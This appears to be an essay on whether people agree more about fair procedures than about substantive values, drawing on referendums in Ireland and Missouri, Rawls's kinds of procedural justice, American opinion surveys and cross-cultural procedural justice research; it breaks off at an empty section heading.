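# Whether people agree more about fair procedures than about substantive values

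## What does it mean to agree on a procedure but not on values?

People who disagree about what is right still have to live under common decisions. Political thinkers have long hoped that such people can at least agree on a fair way to make those decisions. A procedure is a rule or method for reaching a decision, such as a vote, a trial, a lottery or a deliberating assembly. A substantive value is a view about which outcomes are good or right, regardless of how people reach them. Procedural justice is the fairness of how people make a decision, not of the decision itself. Whether people agree more about procedures than about substantive values depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "agree" means.

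Ireland's abortion referendum of May 2018 shows that people can accept the result of a vote while still opposing what it decided. The Eighth Amendment, adopted by referendum in 1983, gave equal standing to the lives of a pregnant woman and her unborn child, which effectively banned abortion (Oppenheim, *Irish abortion referendum*, 2018). Voters chose to replace it by 1,429,981 to 723,632, according to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*. The Irish News' *Abortion referendum result 'tragedy of historic proportions'* (2018) reports two reactions from the losing side. Mattie McGrath, an independent member of parliament who had argued for a No vote, said, "The people have spoken and I accept the will of the people." The campaign group Save the 8th also conceded, but added that a wrong did not become a right simply because the majority supported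 it. Its spokesman, John McGuirk, told the broadcaster RTÉ that the new abortion law was bound to pass but promised to oppose it anyway, Oppenheim reported.

Neither man had changed his mind about abortion, but both accepted that a vote would settle what the constitution contained, though they may not have accepted this in the same sense.

### Where the line blurs

Choosing between a referendum, a parliamentary vote and a court ruling is a meta-level choice, meaning a choice about how to decide a matter rather than a decision on the matter itself. The two levels are often easy to tell apart. In a criminal trial, the order of speeches is a formal matter of procedure, and the length of the sentence is an outcome. The presumption of innocence is harder to place. In *Procedural Justice and Information in Conflict-Resolving Institutions* (2003), the philosopher Kenneth Ehrenberg points out that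 it belongs to the procedure, because it governs how the trial runs, but also has a good deal of moral substance. He therefore prefers to contrast procedural justice with "outcome justice".

The right to vote is both procedural and substantive. In *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), the philosopher Joshua Cohen calls it transparently procedural in one way, because there is no democratic procedure without it. But he argues that every adult should have it because citizens have moral and religious convictions that give them reason to speak on public affairs, and because an equal vote publicly recognises them as equals. Someone who thinks that one class of people counts for less than another has no reason to see universal suffrage as a neutral method. Accepting equal access to the vote also limits how a person can argue about outcomes, since they cannot consistently claim, within the process,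 that some people's interests matter less.

The political theorist Michael Walzer, whom Ehrenberg quotes, held that nobody can defend a procedural arrangement without some substantive argument, so agreement on a procedure may already contain some agreement on values. The distinction between procedure and values is still useful, because "nobody let me speak" and "they reached the wrong answer" are different complaints, and a person can have either one without the other.

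Agreement on a procedure may also hide disagreement about why the procedure is worth having. *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* (Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott, 2021) describes two philosophical accounts of why a court should hear the accused. Instrumentalists value the hearing because it makes a correct verdict more likely. Dignitarians value it because it treats the accused as someone who can reason and explain himself. Both will support the same hearing in nearly every trial. But when guilt is already certain, the hearing can't improve the verdict, so only dignitarians still have a reason to insist on it.

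### Three kinds of procedural justice

How much a fair procedure can settle depends on whether anyone has an independent test of the right outcome. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice on this basis.

Suppose several people must divide a cake, and equal shares are fair. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece after the others have chosen. A cutter who wants as much cake as possible will cut equal slices. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because a standard for the fair result exists before the procedure starts, and the procedure is sure to meet it. He thought such procedures were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical importance.

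A criminal trial is his example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has an independent standard: the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no feasible set of rules guarantees that result. A court can follow the law carefully, with nobody at fault, and still convict an innocent person.

In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for judging the outcome, so any outcome is fair if the procedure was followed correctly. Rawls's example is gambling. If people bet voluntarily, nobody cheats, and each bet has an expected gain of zero, the final distribution of cash is fair, or at least not unfair, whoever holds the money. The bets must actually take place, because almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, and that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair.

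*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, groups the cake and the trial together as "impure" cases because in both, the justice of the outcomes makes the procedure just. Its example of a pure case is a lottery, where the justice of the procedure makes the outcome just.

These examples are less encouraging than they look for people who disagree about values. Cutting and choosing works because everyone already thinks equal shares are fair. Someone who thinks the hungriest person should get the most has no reason to like the method. A trial needs agreement that the aim is to convict the guilty and only the guilty, and even then people can disagree about how many wrongful acquittals to risk to avoid one wrongful conviction. Gambling needs no agreement about who should end up with the money, but only because the players have no prior view about who deserves it. People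 in a dispute over values usually have such a view.

They may therefore place the same institution in different categories. Rawls notes that a utilitarian, who judges every distribution by the total satisfaction it produces, has to treat the basic institutions of society as imperfect procedural justice, whereas he hoped to treat them as pure procedural justice. Something similar seems to have happened in Ireland. For Save the 8th, the abortion question had a right answer and the voters got it wrong, much as a jury can reach the wrong verdict. Another citizen might think that the right law on abortion is whatever a fair vote makes it. Both can accept the count, but the vote has much less moral authority for Save the 8th.

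### Four things that "agreeing on a procedure" can mean

When someone reports that people agree on a procedure, the claim could be any of these:

1. They endorse the same abstract ideal, such as "hear both sides".
2. They prefer the same specific rule, such as a simple majority of everyone who votes.
3. They accept a particular result that the rule has produced.
4. They still support the rule after losing under it.

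Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

The abstract ideal is the easiest to endorse because it commits people to so little. Meyerson and colleagues describe the common law's hearing rule, which requires many judges and officials to give people a fair opportunity to put their case. The rule has long had wide appeal. In 1723 an English judge remarked that even God did not condemn Adam before asking what he could say in his defence. But courts call the rule's content "chameleon-like". In a criminal trial it can require a full oral hearing with a lawyer, while someone who has been refused a licence renewal may only get a chance to respond in writing. Two people could both believe in hearing both sides and still disagree about what that requires in every case between these two. Psychologists call the chance to state one's case before a decision "voice". Meyerson and colleagues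 say people judge whether an authority has treated them fairly by four things, which are voice, respect, neutrality and trustworthiness. People can all value voice but disagree about how much is enough or who should have it.

"Letting the people decide" could describe more than one voting rule. Missouri lets citizens propose laws and constitutional amendments by petition and pass them by popular vote. In August 2026 the state legislature asked voters to approve Amendment 4, under which such an initiative would have had to win in each of the state's eight congressional districts. A majority in a single district could then have blocked what the rest of the state wanted. The amendment got 19.7% of the vote (Winger, 2026, *Missouri Voters Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives*), so citizens' constitutional amendments still need only a simple majority (Kellogg, 2026, *Missouri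 voters reject Amendment 4*).

Accepting a result is a separate matter, and it comes in degrees. Someone on the losing side can admit that the count was honest, obey the new law, decline to obstruct it, or stop campaigning against it. During the Irish count, Fianna Fáil leader Micheál Martin expected most of his party's members of parliament to respect the vote and not try to frustrate the legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland's abortion referendum result in five charts*. McGuirk conceded but meant to go on fighting. He may have conceded out of respect for the referendum, or only because his side had lost the count. Meyerson and colleagues explain that social scientists draw a similar distinction between people who obey the law to avoid punishment and people who obey because they think the authorities are entitled to obedience, though the two can look identical from the outside.

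Acceptance is also hard to interpret when people got what they wanted. Outcome favorability is how far a decision matches a person's wishes. Meyerson and colleagues define it more narrowly, as personal gain, and distinguish it from outcome fairness, which is whether the outcome was deserved. Disputes over values need the wider definition, because many No voters in Ireland wanted the ban for moral reasons and stood to gain nothing personally. If a Yes voter praised the referendum afterwards, that was weak evidence that they believed in referendums. Praise from a No voter is stronger evidence, because they lost.

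Continued support after a loss is the most demanding of the four, and Missouri shows why it is hard to interpret. In 2024, 51.6% of voters there approved a constitutional right to abortion. Republican lawmakers put the matter back on the ballot as Amendment 3, arguing that voters had not understood the first measure, and in November 2026 about 55% rejected the proposed ban. Spoerre (2026), in *Missouri rejected another abortion ban. Republicans say they're not giving up*, reported that lawyers on the losing side were already examining their remaining options. Going back to the voters respects the procedure, but arguing that they misunderstood the question casts doubt on its last result. The same legislature had also tried, with Amendment 4, to make citizens' initiatives harder to pass.

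### Two hypotheses about the meta-level

One hypothesis is that people disagree less about how to settle disputes than about the values in dispute. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire, whom Cohen quotes at length in order to disagree with him, wrote that "outcomes are by their nature open to dispute, but processes need not be." Hampshire argued that almost every morality recognises certain evils, such as starvation, torture and enslavement, and that societies need fair ways of settling disputes to avoid them. People with very different ideals can see this, so they have reason to put fair procedure ahead of their own ideals in normal circumstances. They can reasonably insist on being heard, but not on winning. Hampshire allowed for exceptions, including extreme forms of religious fundamentalism.

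The rival hypothesis is that people judge rules by the outcomes they expect from them, so those who disagree about outcomes come to disagree about rules. (Choosing a rule fairly may also require a further procedure, but that is a separate problem.) In Cohen's example, everyone in a society of several religions agrees to settle disputes democratically, and a majority then passes a constitutional amendment that requires worship on Sundays. The minority keep their votes and their freedom to campaign for repeal, so by purely procedural standards they have lost fairly. They may reply that a procedure that can produce such a law was never fair, but then they and the majority no longer agree on the procedure. It is also hard to see how they could have consented to the procedure beforehand if they regard their day of worship as a duty rather than a preference.

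A defender of Hampshire could propose a more protective procedure, such as requiring a supermajority for any law that touches religion. Cohen thinks this "gives away the game", because the reason for calling the rule fairer is that it protects religious practice, and the importance of religious practice is a substantive value.

Cohen argues that if people with different moralities can agree on democratic procedure, they can also agree on some substantive matters, such as liberty of conscience. He compares the idea that moral diversity prevents agreement on everything except procedures to the idea that a dispute among philosophers of mathematics could leave us with theorems about even numbers but none about odd ones. This is a strong argument about what a commitment to democracy implies, but it is much weaker as a prediction about how many people will agree on what, because people can support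 majority rule for years without accepting everything that Cohen thinks follows from it.

Constitutions depend on the hope that citizens who will never agree about religion or taxes can agree on how to make laws. Proposals to choose an AI's values through an agreed procedure depend on the same hope. If the rival hypothesis is right, and people disagree about procedures for the same reasons they disagree about values, citizens will fight over the constitution too, and looking for an agreed procedure will do little to settle an AI's values.

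The Missouri votes show how hard it is to distinguish between the hypotheses using election results alone. Voters split roughly 55 to 45 over abortion and 80 to 20 over the district rule, which looks like far more agreement on the procedure. In November they also approved Amendment 6, which stops lawmakers from changing citizen-made laws without another public vote, as Kellogg reported in *Missouri passes Amendment 6* (2026). But the August measure was on a primary ballot, with a different set of voters, and voters can reject one very demanding rule without agreeing on the best one. The totals also don't show why people voted as they did. Some may have thought the district rule unfair whoever it helped, while others may have had an initiative of their own that they hoped to pass. We could tell these groups apart only once the simple majority began to produce laws they hated.

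## Do surveys show more agreement on procedures than on policies?

Many American political scientists of the 1950s shared Hampshire's hope, and some treated it as a fact. They believed a democracy could survive only if its citizens agreed on fundamentals, usually meaning the rules for winning power rather than the policies the winners would pass. Berelson (1952), in *Democratic Theory and Public Opinion*, complained that opinion researchers had neglected what their data could add to democratic theory. Two years later he and two colleagues wrote that "a basic consensus must bind together the contending parties." The economist Joseph Schumpeter wanted "all the interests that matter" to be practically unanimous about the structure of society. Few of these writers said how much agreement was enough, and they had survey evidence only for the broadest principles.

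### Ann Arbor and Tallahassee

In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) tested the belief on one per cent of the registered voters in each of two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They asked these voters about five abstract statements: that democracy is the best form of government, that majority vote should decide who holds public office, that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions and to try to become the majority. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of voters agreed with each statement, and party, income and education made little difference.

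The interviewers also asked about ten specific statements that Prothro and Grigg had derived from the abstract ones. Here are the ten, each with the answer the abstract principles imply and the towns where most voters gave the opposite one.

| Statement | Implied answer | Majority gave the opposite answer in |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | Disagree | Tallahassee |
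| Only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects | Disagree | Both towns |
| White people should stop a legally elected black mayor from taking office | Disagree | Neither |
| People should stop a legally elected communist mayor from taking office | Disagree | Both towns |
| A doctors' association may try to get doctors to vote as a bloc | Agree | Both towns |
| A person may give a speech against churches and religion | Agree | Neither |
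| A person may give a speech for government ownership of big industries | Agree | Neither |
| A communist may give a speech for communism | Agree | Tallahassee |
| A black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Neither |
| A communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Both towns |

Agreement didn't reach 90% on any of the ten statements, in either town or in the two combined. On six of them, voters in both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity. Voters came nearer to consensus on the statement about taxpayers, but most took the side that contradicted the principle. Even among the highly educated, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee wanted to keep non-taxpayers out of such a referendum, although nearly everyone had said that each citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy.

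Prothro and Grigg chose a sample that favoured the consensus theory, since registered voters in university towns are more educated and more involved in politics than most people. But the ten statements may not all follow from the five principles. Someone can believe in majority rule without believing that it entitles a medical association to organise a bloc vote. For the taxpayers' referendum, Prothro and Grigg argued by syllogism: every citizen should have an equal chance, non-taxpayers are citizens, so non-taxpayers should vote. They accepted that limiting the vote might be good policy, but said that it contradicts the principle as stated. Their logic is sound, but people who agree with a one-line principle may have exceptions in mind, and those exceptions can differ from person to person.

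Many of the exceptions seem to reflect what people thought of the beneficiary. Four of the ten statements concern communists or black candidates running for or taking office, and another concerns a communist speaker. Prothro and Grigg inferred that voters who would silence a communist were reacting to communism and not to free speech, which they supported in general. That fits the hypothesis that people judge rules by the outcomes they expect from them. However, highly educated voters were the most opposed to limiting the vote to the well-informed, though they had the least to lose from such a limit. This result fits the hypothesis less well, at least if the outcomes are selfish ones.

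People in Tallahassee also acted more democratically than their survey answers suggested. There, 42.0% said a black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, but a few months earlier a black candidate had campaigned actively for the office, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct him. Prothro and Grigg attributed this partly to apathy, and they thought democracy might depend more on habit than on conscious agreement. A procedure can evidently work for some time among people who would reject parts of it if asked.

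### Do politicians agree more than voters?

The people who operate the rules may agree on them more than ordinary voters do. McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, compared 3,020 delegates and alternates to the 1956 party conventions, whom he called "influentials", with 1,484 adults from a national sample. He counted 75% agreement as consensus, whereas Prothro and Grigg had wanted something close to their 98%. The choice of threshold matters a good deal, but the results from Ann Arbor and Tallahassee would not have supported the theory even at 75%. The only democratic answer to reach that level in both towns was that a person should be allowed to speak for government ownership of industry.

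McClosky found that the influentials were more committed to democratic rules than the electorate was, and he called them the "carriers of the Creed". On this view, a democracy can do without procedural consensus among its citizens if its politicians have enough of it. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, disputed the theory and the evidence in both McClosky's article and Prothro and Grigg's. *The Fallacy of Democratic Elitism* argues more specifically that the important comparison is between competing groups of politicians, not between politicians and the public. A high average commitment among politicians may not protect democratic rules if the party about to win office falls below that average.

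*Use My Words against Me*, a more recent study of American state and local politicians, found that many of them were no more committed to democratic principles than the public. Crowder-Meyer et al. (2025), in *People or Elite Centered Democracy*, asked elected officials how much direct say citizens should have in government decisions, and found that one of the important influences on their answers was how safe their own seats were. Politicians may like the rules partly because they have done well under them.

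### Comparing like with like

None of these studies compares procedures with policies. Prothro and Grigg compared abstract procedures with concrete ones. Majority rule is an abstract procedure, while an abortion law is a concrete policy. The gap between the 95% support they found for majority rule and an even split over abortion could come from either difference, so it doesn't show that people agree about procedures but not about values.

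Abstract values get wide agreement too. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people in different countries rank the values that guide their lives. In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, people on average ranked benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone) highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. Schoolteachers in 56 countries and students in 54 produced much the same order. These are averages, so two countries can match even if the people within each disagree. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that only procedures get wide agreement in the abstract. In Pew Research Center figures that Brewminate (2025) republished, 84% of Americans called it very important that the country respects the rights and freedoms of all people. This is a substantive value,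 and its support is almost as high as support for majority rule was in Ann Arbor.

Theiss-Morse (2002), in *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy*, notes that Americans also agree on policy goals such as less crime, better schools and better national security, but would probably disagree heatedly about how to achieve them. They also disagree about which problem is most important. When she and John Hibbing asked about the country's most important problem in a 1998 national survey, crime was the most common answer, but only 6.5% gave it.

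So abstract procedures should be compared with abstract values, and concrete procedures with concrete policies. Agreement is roughly equal in the first comparison, with large majorities supporting both the procedures and the values. In the second, about 66% of Irish voters chose to replace the abortion ban and about 55% of Missouri voters rejected a new ban, while the larger side had less than 75% on most of Prothro and Grigg's concrete procedures. Missouri's 80 to 20 vote against the district rule shows that people sometimes agree more about a concrete procedure. But the questions in these comparisons come from different places and decades, and the choice of questions strongly affects the result. Procedures would look more consensual than policies in a survey about jury trial and abortion, but probably less consensual in one about the Electoral College and free school education.

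There is therefore much better evidence for a difference between abstract and concrete questions than for one between procedures and policies. A proper test would ask the same people abstract and concrete questions about both procedures and policies, using questions that were not chosen for being controversial or easy.

### What Americans want from the process

Political scientists have studied procedural preferences far less than policy preferences, and John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse did more than most to change this. They treated process as others had treated policy, as a spectrum on which people can place both their own preference and where they think the government actually stands. At one end ordinary people make all the decisions, and at the other elected officials do.

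In *Process Preferences and American Politics*, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse (2001) reported that people's satisfaction with the political process was related to how much they approved of government and how willing they were to comply with its decisions. They accepted that policy also affects these attitudes, but argued that process matters in its own right.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, in *Attitudes toward Specific Processes*, found that respondents' preferences were, on average, right in the middle of the spectrum. They wanted to shift some power from elected officials to the people, but keep the officials. This doesn't establish that people agree on a moderate position, because a public split between the two ends could have the same average. Two people at the midpoint could also want different procedures, such as more referendums or shorter terms of office, and each could dislike the other's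 proposal.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse themselves pointed out another weakness of the spectrum in *Stealth Democracy*. It only offers a choice between the people and elected officials, so anyone who distrusts politicians appears to want more popular participation. Their 1998 survey therefore also asked about other decision makers, and this changed what people appeared to want. Nearly a third of respondents thought the government would run better if successful business people made the decisions, and a similar share said the same of unelected, independent experts. Almost half agreed with at least one of the two statements.

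Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that many Americans want "stealth democracy", named after stealth aircraft, which people know exist but which rarely show up on radar. In a stealth democracy, people could hold the government to account if they wanted to, but impartial decision makers would normally govern without involving them. On this account, people most dislike decision makers who profit at their expense, and most would be happy not to take part if they could be sure this wasn't happening.

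Some of the survey answers are close to a consensus, but not the one that theorists of the 1950s had in mind. Theiss-Morse reports that 86% thought politicians would do more good if they stopped talking and acted on important problems. Sixty per cent agreed that "what people call compromise is really just selling out on one's principles." The first question is easy to agree with, since few people oppose action on important problems. Still, legislatures handle disagreement through debate and compromise, and a large share of the public appeared to see these as signs that something had gone wrong.

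Theiss-Morse's explanation suggests that many Americans preferred a quiet, expert procedure because they thought there was no real disagreement to settle. In the 1998 survey, 80% believed that Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, though Americans plainly did not. Someone who believes that everyone shares the same goals will see government as a matter of competent management, and will suspect that special interests are behind any long argument. Hampshire, by contrast, thought that people could agree on a procedure because they knew they disagreed about values. Agreement on a procedure that depends on believing there is no disagreement might not last once people find out what their neighbours want.

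Later researchers have questioned parts of the stealth account. *Stealth Democracy Revisited* (2017) re-examined the claim that people want experts to make decisions, and argued more generally that scholars have defined "process" poorly. MacInnis, Anderson and Krosnick (2018) found in national surveys from 2015 and 2017 that Americans want their representatives to pay close attention to the general public's preferences when they vote on laws. This finding can be consistent with the stealth account, because a person may want politicians to follow public opinion without having to go to a meeting about it. But surveys will give different impressions of what people want depending on whether they offer "experts" or "the general public" as an option.

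### How firm are these preferences?

*Stealth Democracy* claims that many people have "vague policy preferences and crystal-clear process preferences". This may be true of their feelings about selfish politicians, but it is doubtful for particular rules, which many people don't know well enough to have a clear view of.

The filibuster, which lets a minority of United States senators block most bills, is one of the most important procedural rules in American politics. In Navigator Research's *The Public's View on Democracy Reform*, only half of respondents said they understood it well, with 19% of Democrats, 19% of Republicans and 15% of independents saying "very well". Yet when Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked about removing a "loophole that allows a small minority of U.S. senators to block legislation", a majority expected a good effect. The word "loophole" implies that the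 rule is a flaw, and a majority might have favored keeping it if the question had called it a safeguard against narrow majorities.

Policy questions have the same trouble with wording, so this isn't evidence that procedural views are weaker. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* argues more broadly that it is unrealistic to treat public opinion as a set of definite preferences for leaders to carry out. But researchers know less about procedural views than about policy views. In *Who Do the People Want to Govern?*, Hibbing, Theiss-Morse and colleagues called scholarly understanding of procedural preferences "disappointing" compared with the theory and the long series of survey questions on policy. Any claim that procedural views are more settled than policy views therefore rests on more limited evidence.

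Satisfaction with the process can also change quickly while the rules stay the same. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, nine in ten Americans approved of President Bush's performance and three in four approved of Congress's, and trust in government reached its highest level in forty years. Power had moved towards the president, the military and appointed officials, who answer less directly to voters. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, who describe the episode in *Stealth Democracy*, acknowledge a surge of patriotism but think that people also liked the process, because partisan disputes had almost vanished and politicians seemed to be working for the general good. Perhaps so, but nearly everyone also wanted what the government was doing, namely to strike back at the attackers. When people agree on the goal, it is hard to tell whether they approve of the process or of where it is heading. (Losing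 an election can shift such judgments too.)

A harder test is whether people will give anything up for a rule they say they support. In *Democracy in America?*, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) repeatedly asked a national sample of Americans to choose between two hypothetical candidates who differed in party and policies. Some candidates also took a position that violated a democratic principle, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party. Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5% of voters would realistically abandon a candidate they otherwise preferred because of such a violation.

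Their model shows why the number can be so low even when nearly everyone supports democracy. A voter weighs the loss from electing an undemocratic candidate against the loss from the other candidate's policies. Voters are more likely to punish a violation when they are more attached to democracy, and less likely when their policy preferences are stronger or the candidates' platforms are further apart. Punishment is also rarer in a polarised electorate, because fewer voters are close enough to the middle to switch without giving up much on policy. So if a country's parties move apart, voters could become less likely to punish violations even while support for democratic rules stays constant in polls.

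The other 96.5% or so aren't necessarily indifferent to the rules. Some may care about them a good deal but care even more about abortion or taxes, and a two-candidate election forces them to choose. They may also doubt that one politician's position could do much damage. But the people who most need a shared procedure, those who disagree deeply about policy, also have the strongest reasons to let their own side break it.

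### Agreement that the process is bad

Recent surveys find that Democrats and Republicans share many views about the political process, mostly negative ones. In a February report by IGC (2026), a research institute at Florida State University, 68% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans said that most politicians act more from self-interest than for the public good, and 74% and 81%, respectively, said that politicians focus too much on short-term effects. These gaps are much smaller than the usual partisan differences over policy.

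In a survey by the Program for Public Consultation, 82% of Americans wanted members of Congress to be more responsive, with no significant difference between the parties. A separate sample rated, from 0 to 10, how much members should take the views of most of their constituents into account when voting on major bills, and how much they actually do. The average was 7.6 for how much they should and 3.7 for how much they do.

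People who share a complaint about politics may still disagree about which rules would fix it. Someone who thinks that politicians are selfish might want term limits, more referendums, stronger courts or an independent commission, and these remedies shift power in different directions. A Democrat and a Republican who both want Congress to listen to the majority may also each assume that the majority is on their side, in which case their agreement would last only until Congress acted. The 80% who wrongly saw a consensus in 1998 suggest that this mistake is common.

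## Do people in different cultures share an idea of fair procedure?

Most of these surveys were of Americans, who live under one constitution and learn about it in similar schools, so any agreement among them might reflect a shared upbringing. Studying people raised elsewhere is a better test. Psychologists who have done this have mostly studied what makes people feel that someone has handled their own dispute fairly, which is a narrower subject than a constitution.

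The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind argued that people look to a procedure for signs of where they stand in their group. If so, three judgments should matter nearly everywhere. Status recognition is people's feeling that others treated them with the dignity and respect due to a full member of the group. Trust in benevolence is the belief that others considered their needs and tried to be fair. Neutrality is the belief that the decision rests on an accurate view of the facts. Meyerson and colleagues' list has three similar items and adds voice.

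### Students in four countries

Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, asked 309 students at Berkeley, 216 at Osnabrück in Germany and 204 at the Chinese University of Hong Kong to recall a recent dispute. The students rated how fair the process had been and answered questions about criteria such as respect, trust and neutrality. In all three places, students who felt more respected tended to rate the process as fairer. The correlation was 0.72 in the United States, 0.61 in Germany and 0.59 in Hong Kong, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlations for trust and neutrality were between 0.51 and 0.61 in all three places, and none of the criteria differed significantly in weight from place to place.

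In a second study, 181 Berkeley students and 164 at Tohoku University in Japan imagined a quarrel over a debt or an insult and rated several ways of handling it. This time the groups differed on one criterion, status recognition, which had a correlation of 0.66 with fairness among the Americans but only 0.35 among the Japanese. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people in egalitarian societies worry more about whether a group accepts them. The three criteria together still explained much of what the Japanese students thought fair.

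Voice also mattered, but mainly through respect, trust and neutrality. In the first study, its correlation with fairness fell from 0.57 to 0.10 once the researchers controlled for those three. People seem to value having a say largely because they take it as a sign that others respect them and are paying attention.

The same students also completed a questionnaire about their values. The American, German and Hong Kong students differed on all ten of its scales, and the Americans and Japanese differed on eight. So groups with different substantive values judged procedures in much the same way, but this supports Hampshire less than it appears to, because the two comparisons measured different things. The researchers compared how highly each group rated the values, whereas for procedures they compared which impressions went along with a rating of "fair". Two groups can match on that while wanting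 very different amounts of respect or consultation. Part of the match also comes from the wording, since one of the two statements that measured trust was "The other person tried to be fair to me."

Lind and colleagues at first measured neutrality with two statements, one about getting the facts right and one about bringing the issues into the open. Answers to the two were less closely correlated in Hong Kong and Japan, so the researchers dropped the statement about openness. They suspected that people who prefer to handle disputes indirectly don't see open discussion as the way to an accurate result. This matters because trials, parliamentary debates and citizens' assemblies all depend on open discussion.

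### Ethnic groups in the United States

Agreement is easier to check within one diverse country, because everyone can answer the same questions in the same language. Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994), in *And Justice for All*, gave African American, Hispanic American, Asian American and European American students a hypothetical conflict and asked how they would like to settle it. All four groups, and both men and women, preferred persuasion and negotiation to the other options. Ethnic differences were statistically significant but small. The best predictor of whether students preferred a procedure was how fair it seemed to them.

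Tyler had reached a similar conclusion about citizens' views of legal procedures in *What is procedural justice?* (1988). People's idea of a fair procedure depended on the situation, not on who they were. For example, people from different backgrounds might agree on what makes a traffic stop fair, and also agree that a custody hearing calls for something different.

However, the students agreed most about persuasion and negotiation, which leave the decision to the people in dispute and so work only if the two sides can reach an agreement. Disputes over abortion or religion need a procedure for when the two sides can't.

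### The same criterion, different conduct

Morris and Leung reviewed this literature in *Justice for all?* (1999) and identified a gap in the evidence that cultures share criteria for fair procedure. Most of the studies asked people in different countries about their own experiences instead of showing everyone the same event. An American and a Japanese student may therefore both connect fairness with respect but have different behaviour in mind.

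Several examples suggest that people in different cultures often judge the same behavior differently. In one study, people in Hong Kong and Japan thought it considerate of a supervisor to discuss a worker's personal difficulties with the team while the worker was away, but people in Britain and the United States thought it inconsiderate. Brazilian negotiators interrupted each other almost ten times as often as American or Japanese negotiators, so an interruption that seems rude in Japan may pass unnoticed in Brazil.

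North Americans and Chinese disputants both want an impartial mediator, but they often differ on who qualifies. North Americans often look for a stranger to both sides, while Chinese disputants tend to look for someone who knows both sides and has a higher standing than either. Each could reject the other's choice, the North Americans because the mediator is too close to the parties and the Chinese because the mediator has no standing with them.

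People also differ over what the third party should do. In *Procedural Justice and Culture*, Leung and Lind (1986) asked students in the United States and Hong Kong about adversary procedures, in which each side presents a case against the other, and non-adversary ones. The American students generally preferred adversary procedures, while the Hong Kong students were indifferent. The results suggested that the Hong Kong students may have liked the control adversary procedures gave them over their case but disliked the confrontation.

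Morris and Leung describe a later study by Leung, which found that both Chinese and American students valued a harmonious outcome. The Chinese students thought bargaining would produce one, and the Americans thought adversary adjudication would. Their different preferences therefore don't seem to come from Chinese students caring about harmony and Americans about winning. Both groups judged procedures by the results they expected, as the rival to Hampshire's hypothesis predicts, but they disagreed about how to get the result they both wanted. Evidence could in principle settle that kind of disagreement, though not one between people who want different results.

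Some disagreements are about who has the authority to decide. The psychologist Günter Bierbrauer compared Germans with Kurdish and Lebanese immigrants in Germany. The immigrants saw religion and tradition as more legitimate guides to resolving conflicts than the Germans did, and state law as less legitimate. Morris and Leung warn that the immigrants' situation, rather than their culture, may explain some of this. If the difference is cultural, though, the three relational criteria can't settle who should decide, because a religious elder and a state judge can both listen politely, care about the parties and get the facts right.

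Dispute procedures end at different points in different cultures. Morris and Leung describe a model of Korean workplace disputes in which the last stage comes after the settlement, when the parties repair their relationship by drinking or singing karaoke together. Western models of conflict typically omit this stage.

### When a manager doesn't ask

Psychologists have studied having a say more than any other feature of fair procedure, mainly in the United States. Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, suspected that people resent having no say only where they expect to have one. Their explanation was power distance, the extent to which people accept inequality between those with more and less formal power as natural or even desirable.

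In the first two studies, students imagined working for a company going through major changes. Some read that their manager consulted employees before deciding, and others read that the manager decided alone. The students then rated how committed they would feel to the company.

| Students | Scale | Manager decided alone | Manager consulted employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first study | 1 to 5 | 2.63 | 3.57 |
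| China | 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.60 |
| United States, second study | 1 to 7 | 3.05 | 4.56 |
| Mexico | 1 to 7 | 3.80 | 4.81 |

American, Chinese and Mexican students all felt more committed to the company when the manager consulted employees than when the manager decided alone. Commitment barely differed between the countries when employees were consulted, but it dropped more among Americans when they were not. A third study found the same pattern in real disputes, where having a say correlated with satisfaction at 0.70 in Germany and 0.50 in Hong Kong.

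This division also exists within countries. Brockner and colleagues surveyed 253 employees at a pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou and divided them by how much power distance they accepted. Employees with more say were more committed to the company among those who accepted less power distance (a correlation of 0.38), but there was no significant relationship among those who accepted more. Individual beliefs about power also accounted for the difference between countries in the three cross-national studies. "Chinese culture" is therefore too coarse an explanation, and a procedure that gives everyone a say would probably matter more to some people in Guangzhou than to their colleagues.

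These effects are modest. The interaction between voice and either culture or power distance explained only one to four per cent of the variation in people's reactions, much less than voice itself did in the cross-national studies. Chinese students also rated the manager who decided alone higher for trying to involve them, at 2.90 out of 5 against 1.60 from the Americans. Some of their tolerance may therefore come from believing that the manager had excluded them less.

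Lind, Tyler and Huo had found that voice was just as closely related to perceived fairness in more hierarchical societies. The two results may be compatible, because Brockner and colleagues measured commitment and satisfaction, not fairness. Employees can think a boss is unfair for not asking their opinion and still be just as committed to the company. In *Cultural Values and Authority Relations* (2000), Tyler, Lind and Huo later reported that people who accept more power distance judge authorities more by whether the outcome favours them and less by how the authorities treat them. If so, people could agree about what is fair and still differ in how much fairness matters to them.

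### Children and the spinning wheel

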